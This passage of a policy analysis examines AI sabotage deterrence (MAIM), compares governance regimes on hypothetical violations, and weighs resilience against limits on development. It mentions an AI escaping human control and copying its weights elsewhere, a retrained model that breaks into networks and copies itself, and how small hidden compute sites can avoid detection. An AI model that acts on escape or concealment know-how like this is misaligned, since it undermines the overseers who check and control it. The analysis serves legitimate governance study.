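In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney condenses the argument into three steps: China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, China would attack, and the United States would back down. He gives them probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the previous steps hold. Multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by at least six months. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that an argument can be likely to fail even if each step is more likely than not to hold.

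### Would a rival fear for its survival?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that if only one state had superintelligence, that state might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful use would reassure the rivals. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its system.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a huge one. If it made research ten times as fast, a developer that started three months before its rival would make what used to be 30 months of progress before the rival began.

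Even a large lead in AI might not let a state dominate its rivals. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) points out that the state would still have to turn human-level AI into wealth and military power, which might not work. Delaney adds that even if a state used superintelligent AI to try to disable all of a rival's nuclear warheads, dozens might survive.

Deterrence, though, depends on what the rival government believes. Mazarr's essay for the think tank RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition and no sudden moment of defeat. China's state security minister did warn in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky 2026, *We're all going to die?*). But that is a fear of being hacked, which gives a government much more reason to improve its defences than to attack a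 laboratory.

### Seeing the danger in time

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully autonomous AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors, as the red line beyond which a rival should expect sabotage. Claude had not reached that point at Anthropic by September 2026, but outsiders know this only because the company published its figures. If a company kept its figures secret, a Chinese intelligence agency would have to find out how much of the research AI did there, and then decide whether 60 or 90 per cent was close enough to full autonomy to justify an attack.

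David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Progress in software makes the problem worse, because satellite images can reveal a new data centre but not a better training method. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues more generally in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

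The two sides also disagree about how much warning there would be. Abecassis thinks that self-improvement might finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years. Even months could be too short if a government had to confirm the evidence, warn its rival and wait for an answer.

Governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

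The comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone can see that a power grid has failed, while a government might attack an AI project in the mistaken belief that it had crossed the line. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If an intelligence agency reviews its rival's progress every three months, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. If both countries do this independently, the chance that at least one of them has a false alarm is 87 per cent.

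Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments can observe these activities more easily. But such a line would block much harmless AI and lose much of the benefit that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to keep.

### Stopping a project or delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of chips is fragile. Mazarr counters that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

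Sabotage may also do less damage than it seems. Developers save versions of a model during training, so they can resume from the last good one. Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, the 29-day training run would take less than four days longer. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

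Delaying a project through sabotage might be enough for a rival that only wants to keep up. If a company is three months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months puts it behind. A delay is much less useful to a government that fears losing control of superintelligence, because the project would still reach the same danger later.

A developer could limit the damage by spreading its work across many sites. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 20 equal sites, the chance of disabling them all is only 12 per cent. On average, two sites would survive, and if they could work together efficiently, they would finish the 29-day run in about 290 days. The attack would therefore delay the project but probably not end it. Small hidden sites would also be hard to attack, because even inspectors would struggle to find their chips.

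Destroying chips also leaves the knowledge of how to train models intact. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a sixth each year, a developer that lost five sixths of its chips could match its old capability a year later without replacing any. In practice it would take longer, because researchers need chips to discover those methods.

A finished model is even harder to destroy, because its developer or thieves can copy the weights to other sites before an attack. Theft might make sabotage less likely, since a government that can steal its rival's best model has less to fear from falling behind, though it would still need enough chips to use the model on the same scale. If the model had escaped human control, bombing one data centre would not remove its copies elsewhere. Gunitsky doubts that anyone could deter such a system, which has no cities or population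 to lose and might not value its own survival.

### Why delay may not deter

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or is successfully attacked. It may therefore race and hope that any attack fails.

The earlier game shows how serious this objection is. Holding back is worth 3 points. Suppose racing succeeds with a gain of G points, but sabotage stops it with probability k. If a stopped racer falls back to 3 points and loses C more in wasted money or other damage, restraint is the better choice only if

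k × C > (1 − k) × G

If failure brings no extra loss, C is zero and racing is worth trying however likely sabotage is to succeed. In the earlier example of a lasting lead, where the gain is 7 points, the extra loss must exceed 7 points to deter racing if sabotage works half the time, but only about 0.4 points if it works 95 per cent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. That loss matters, but it is probably small compared with the prize they describe. To deter a determined racer, a state would therefore need sabotage that almost never failed, or would have to threaten something other than the AI project. Abecassis calls the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment, and warns that punishment is much more likely to escalate.

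### Could the attacks stay limited?

States already carry out cyberattacks on each other without going to war, so threats of the mildest forms of sabotage are believable. Threats of missile strikes on another nuclear power's territory are less so. China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, as Delaney observes, and Washington might wrongly dismiss the next one as a bluff.

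Hendrycks and Khoja propose an escalation ladder, in which a state begins with small attacks and gives its rival time to back down before each larger one. They also argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but this comparison has the same weakness as the precedents in MIRI's draft, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

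An escalation ladder also gives both sides a reason to hurry. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then block any attack. A first small attack would show the leader that its rival was worried, giving it a reason to speed up development, and the rival would have a reason to skip the early steps of the ladder.

Russia is a further difficulty. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, notes that Russia has little chance of winning the race and thus a strong motive to disrupt it. Russia has no leading AI project to lose, so the threat of sabotage in return would hardly restrain it.

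### How nuclear deterrence differs

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **What provokes a response** | A nuclear attack | Progress that a rival considers dangerous |
| **Observability** | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Agencies have to infer what a model can do |
| **Survivable forces** | Each side can retaliate after a first strike | Each side's AI projects must stay easy to disable |
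| **Attribution** | A missile's path usually shows who fired it | An attacker can hide, or make sabotage look like a fault |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is in survivable forces. Nuclear missiles on submarines would survive a surprise attack, so neither side gains by striking first. MAIM depends on first strikes, so Mazarr says it inverts the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, which does not need retaliation, or attribution either, because an anonymous attack disrupts a project just as effectively as an open one.

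Anonymous sabotage can still do damage, but if early attacks are supposed to warn a rival that it has gone too far, the rival has to know who attacked and why. An American company whose training run failed mysteriously might blame China, Russia, a criminal gang or its own engineers. It might then change nothing, or its government might retaliate against the wrong country.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles by limiting their defences, partly so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. But laboratory security, unlike missile defence, has more than one purpose. The measures that keep out Chinese saboteurs also keep out criminals and terrorists who want to steal the laboratory's models.

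### What changed in 2026

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted MAIM as a doctrine. The nearest thing to a proposal for one came in August, when a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes urged the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. Stokes wanted officials to consider options up to military strikes on Chinese data centres. Many critics called this reckless, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI hazards. The proposal is a think tank's advice, but Chinese planners could reasonably read it as a sign of what some Americans have in mind.

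Iran had already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, during its war with the United States. The attacks show that states now treat data centres as military targets. They are weak evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

AI has also become much better at hacking. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. Such models could make sabotage easier, but they also help defenders find weaknesses first. The country with the best models gets the best tools for both attack and defense. This is a problem for MAIM, because the country that is behind has the greatest need to attack. That country's disadvantage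 may be modest as long as open-weight models stay only months behind the best models.

Faster AI-driven research leaves less time to decide what to do after a warning. Claude's role in Anthropic's research has grown faster than governments usually negotiate agreements.

American policy advice has mostly moved towards protecting data centres. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls keeping them running a national security priority, and ARI (2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. Both are sensible responses to ordinary threats. But if American generals might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, this designation would make even the lower steps of the escalation ladder more dangerous. Better protection against hackers could also increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns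 that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

### A substitute for rules or a way to enforce them

Some critics would give up the threat of sabotage altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other's projects closely, keeps up in AI and makes its own society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting it. These plans would reduce the temptation to strike first. They suit a gradual transition, which Mazarr expects, but do little to slow a company that is about to lose control of its model. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for inspectors to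 verify any later limit.

MAIM is a poor substitute for regulation because it leaves each government to decide in secret what its rival may build, how much evidence justifies sabotage and how much damage to do. It is more convincing as a description of what could happen without regulation. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. A government convinced that its survival was at stake would probably consider acting on those preparations, even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

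Delaney shows that whether to encourage such a standoff depends on how one compares the possible disasters. Suppose threats of sabotage would slow the race enough to cut the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from 20 to 10 per cent, but would add a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Someone who considers the two disasters equally bad should accept the threats in that case, but should reject them if the slowdown would reduce the risk of losing control by only 2 percentage points.

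The threat of sabotage makes most sense as the last sanction behind a treaty, which is the role of force in MIRI's draft. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's tools "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. A treaty would replace secret judgements about a rival's progress with a published limit, such as a cap on training compute, and inspectors could check suspicions before anyone acted on them. In the game, this raises the chance of detection and lowers the chance of a false accusation. Sabotage could then serve as a penalty that neither country can veto, though carrying it out against a nuclear power would be as dangerous as it is without a treaty.

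## The proposals compared on the same violations

Threats of sabotage target governments, while California's fines target companies. It is easier to compare regimes this different by asking how each would handle the same four violations:

- a domestic run, in which a Californian company secretly uses 100,000 H100 chips for 58 days to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and keeps the model for internal use
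- an offshore run, in which the company's subsidiary does the same in a country that has no AI law and has signed no AI agreement
- a military run, in which a government does the same in an army data centre
- a retrained model, which five people make by downloading an open-weight model and training it to break into networks and copy itself

The three secret runs exceed every compute limit in the table. The entries for bills and proposals assume that governments adopt them as drafted.

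| Regime | What it regulates | Who checks | Whose law | Sanction | Violations it would detect and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Models on the EU market | AI Office | EU | Fines up to 3% of revenue, recall | Company runs, but only if the model reaches the EU market |
| **California and New York laws** | Companies' safety promises and reports | State officials | State | Fines up to $1 million or $3 million | Might detect the domestic run, can't stop it |
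| **June export order** | Foreign access to two finished models | Commerce Department | US | Prison, fines | None |
| **White House accord** | Companies' internal controls | Auditors and boards | None | None | Might detect the domestic run, can't stop it |
| **Amodei's outline** | Pace of AI progress | Embedded evaluators | US | Left to Congress | Might detect the domestic run |
| **Sanders and Casar bill** | Superintelligence, training from 10^25 operations | New AI department | US | Prison, dissolution | Could stop the domestic run if it found it |
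| **FRONTIER Act** | Models above 10^26 operations | Licensed evaluators | US | Suspension, fines, prison | Could stop the domestic run if it found it and the risk was imminent |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Release and use of dangerous models | Self-certified evaluators | US | Court order | Could block use of the domestic model after proof in court |
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | Training, chips and research | US and Chinese inspectors | Treaty and members' laws | Sanctions, force | Domestic run, probably the offshore run |
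| **Chip export controls** | Who may have advanced chips | Commerce Department | US, including foreign factories | Fines, prison, loss of supplies | None, but could slow a Chinese military run |
| **US–China incident channel** | Nothing, only passes on warnings | Each government | None | None | None |
| **International inspectorate** | Declared sites | Inspectors | Treaty | Report to the UN Security Council | Might detect the domestic run |
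| **Certification of countries** | National AI rules | National regulators and an international body | Members' laws | Trade restrictions | Might deter the offshore run if its host needs the trade |
| **Joint laboratory** | All advanced AI built elsewhere | Not specified | Treaty | Not specified | Unknown |
| **Agreed warning signs** | Work that continues after a warning | Each government | Political agreement | Not specified | Domestic run, if the agreed measurements reveal it |
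| **Threat of sabotage** | A rival's progress | Intelligence agencies | None | Sabotage, missile strikes | Might delay any large run it finds |

### Failures with a common cause

To detect the domestic run, most of these regimes would rely heavily on what companies tell them. The EU, California and New York learn about internal models mainly from company reports, which would omit a hidden training run. Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would see unredacted records, but the company could leave the run out of those too. Inspectors would be more likely to find the run by accounting for the chips. It uses about a sixth of the cluster's annual capacity, so even a rough comparison of electricity use with declared work should reveal a gap. MIRI's draft requires checks on how chips are used, while the American laws and bills concentrate on models.

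An American law might not apply to the offshore run, because American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and a subsidiary is legally a separate company. An AI law could use the wording of American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, which bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. But American inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter the data centre. Chip controls don't cover this case, because the November rules exempt buyers with American headquarters.

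In the military case, the violator is a great power, which can block every sanction in the table except sabotage. The EU's AI Act exempts military AI, and California can't regulate the US armed forces. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to suspend a project run by the president's generals. The United States and China could veto a response in both MIRI's Executive Council and the UN Security Council. Congress could refuse to pay for an American project, as it did in 1973 to end the bombing of Cambodia, but it would first have to learn that the project existed.

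The retrained model escapes these proposals because retraining takes so little computation. A server with eight H200 chips performs about 8 × 10^21 operations in a month and costs about $12,000 to rent for that month, at $2 per chip per hour. MIRI's draft allows ten times as much computation for retraining an existing model, and requires registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s. Sanders and Casar's proposal might outlaw the model whatever its size, but their new department would have little chance of finding it before it attacked someone.

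### How small a hidden site can be

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory compare eight proposals, including those of MIRI and ControlAI, to find the point at which enforcement fails. They divide enforcement into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect that the first two tasks will remain possible as dangerous models come to need less computation, but that finding hidden chips will not.

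A data centre with 10,000 H100s can be recognised in satellite images by its unusually large cooling plant. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure comes from this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a state that disguises its buildings could hide more.

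Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in three days and reach 10^25 in a month, but they would need almost eight years to reach 10^27, the cap in ControlAI's plan. That plan also bans any data centre faster than 10^19 operations per second. A site with 10,000 H100s has that peak speed and is about the size that satellites can recognise.

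ControlAI's cap is therefore far easier to enforce than MIRI's. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the 10^27 cap would not have stopped them. To stop such models, ControlAI would have to rely on its separate bans on dangerous abilities.

### How scholars sort and judge the proposals

Much of the scholarship groups proposals by what an institution would do, not by whether it could stop a violator. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorted them into seven models:

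- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- doing research jointly
- distributing the benefits of AI

The UN's scientific panel fits the first model, for example, and the US–China incident channel fits emergency response. The models are a useful guide to what governments might want, but Maas and Villalobos leave it to later research to determine which ones work. They do report a strong objection to copying the nuclear inspectorate, which is that it took decades to develop. The IAEA began in 1957, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961 and gained its strongest inspection powers only in 1997.

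Scholefield, Martin and Barten's 2025 review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed compute thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. It recommends a treaty under which a network of government safety institutes audits any model above a threshold and can pause its development if the risk is unacceptable. The treaty would probably deal with the domestic run if the company declared it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals it reviews all depend on technical tools that aren't yet reliable enough.

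Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge broad strategies by the dangers that would remain. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a permanent dictatorship:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US government project to win the race** | High | Low | High | High |
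| **Light regulation** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Both authors work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and the ratings are their own judgement. The halt's low rating for misuse is justified only if it also restricts existing open-weight models, as the retrained model shows. Its low rating for war assumes that states accept the halt, since MIRI's own draft allows members to bomb states that don't.

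### Disagreements about facts and about values

Two governments that agree on the chance of a catastrophe can still disagree on whether the benefits justify the risk. More research won't settle that, because they differ in their values. If one puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other at 95, they disagree about a fact, and evidence could bring them closer.

The dispute over countries that might defy a ban is mostly factual. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might build superintelligence if its leaders believed this carried a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, expect few such states because they think that building it would kill everyone and that leaders who understood this would hold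 back.

Researchers also disagree about what governments can achieve. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts many overlapping institutions instead of a single strong one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical of global bodies and recommends that the United States concentrate on private governance at home, partly because private organisations can work across borders more easily than governments. So far, events support both papers' doubts about a strong global institution. But overlapping or private bodies are no better at stopping the military run, because none of them can command an army.

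Deciding who should bear the burden of proof depends on values as well as facts. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that officials must prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to prove it safe. Tests often can't prove either, so the choice largely decides whether the public or the company bears the consequences of uncertainty.

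Governments can ban something that doesn't exist. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, though nobody is known to have cloned a person. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published by the magazine Persuasion in reply to Miotti, argues that such bans are impossible, but the real question is whether superintelligence is likely enough to justify banning it.

### Resilience instead of limits

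Some researchers take advanced AI seriously but reject limits on development as the main answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots opinions by how far people accept that AI could transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects.

Many AI executives accept the first point and neglect the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. People with the opposite view treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three authors say they take both points seriously, a position that has been neglected.

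In their example from medicine, AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They ask how institutions could test drugs faster without becoming careless, rather than assuming that AI will cure nearly everything or that the trials make this impossible. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast society changes.

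They also doubt that recursive self-improvement is as close as some forecasts suggest. Models have advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, but much less on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. This is evidence that AI cannot yet replace whole research teams, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies, where much of the work is improving code and test scores, which are easy to check.

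Their main defence is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case for it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of circulation relies on a single chokepoint, and that one discovery that makes training much cheaper could remove it. They would rather search for weaknesses in the computers of hospitals and power grids, pay people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

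A single control on models that stops 80 per cent of attackers would stop none once someone publishes an equally capable model. Three separate defences that each stop half of all attackers would together let 12.5 per cent through, and they would keep working after the model is public. The 12.5 per cent figure assumes that attackers who get past one defence are no more likely than others to get past the next.

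The argument has some historical support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Free tools have also been able to find software flaws faster than any person for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that they became a standard part of defence. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, however, those tools didn't choose their own targets.

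Resilience would not reveal or stop any of the three secret training runs. It is most useful against the retrained model, where nearly every regime in the table is ineffective, because good defenses can protect a hospital even if no one knows who is attacking it. It also avoids the prisoner's dilemma, since a country gains from securing its own power grid even if its rivals race ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, makes a similar case to governments that want to win, arguing that the value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents and misuse.

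### The replies from supporters of limits

Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up everywhere, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. A software company can release a fix overnight, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at those points. This is a good answer for amateur attackers but a less convincing one for state laboratories.

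A deeper objection is that resilience works best when attackers are no cleverer than defenders. A superintelligent system that could out-plan people in every field might find a way through several defences at once, and the multiplication above would no longer hold. The Knight essay deals mainly with people who misuse AI, so it leaves this objection largely unanswered. Kapoor and colleagues count alignment among the defences and expect bottlenecks to give society time to adapt. The two camps therefore disagree most about whether society will have that time.

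The proposals differ less on what to do in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to a dangerous model may help in the short run. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, takes a middle position. It recommends stronger public health plans and defences against hacking, but says resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". In practice, the proposals differ over which measure should get most of the money and political effort. Limits on a few companies are simpler to order than resilience measures. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate over a long period, which the US government does badly.

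### The danger of too much control

A government strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence might abuse that power. According to Maas and Villalobos, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects that central control over advanced models would help already powerful companies and criminals willing to steal the models, at the expense of everyone else's freedom. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam calls concentration of power the greatest risk and wants many widely available AI systems instead.

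Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that widely available models could let more people cause mass deaths, but thinks a strict effort to contain those models would fail and damage freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan explain how control could keep growing. As training becomes cheaper, more people can break a limit, so officials have to watch more people and restrict more research. The earlier calculation for MIRI's draft supports their argument, since the size limit for unregistered clusters soon reached home computers.

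*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also from the book's website, argues that governments already regulate a great many things and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. The comparison is less reassuring about this treaty than about treaties in general, because nuclear inspectors don't need to know what ordinary companies do with their computers, and arms treaties don't forbid professors to teach a subject. Scher and colleagues admit that a ban could expand state power at home, but they think safeguards could prevent abuse, and they point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

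Opponents of strict control can share the fear behind MIRI's argument that a race would concentrate power even more. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises the idea that a careful company should race ahead to gain time to make AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. He thinks this plan amounts to the same thing as openly seeking dominance, since both rest on a small group's belief that it can be trusted with the technology.

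The danger differs greatly between the designs in the table. Whoever seized a joint laboratory would have no equally powerful rival. MIRI's draft bans everyone from building superintelligence, including the governments that enforce the ban, and has American and Chinese inspectors watch each other. That makes it hard for either country to exploit the ban alone, but the two could still agree to relax the rules for themselves while enforcing them on everyone else. Giving other countries a vote would make this harder. So would an expiry date, because the two governments would then need other members' consent to keep their powers.
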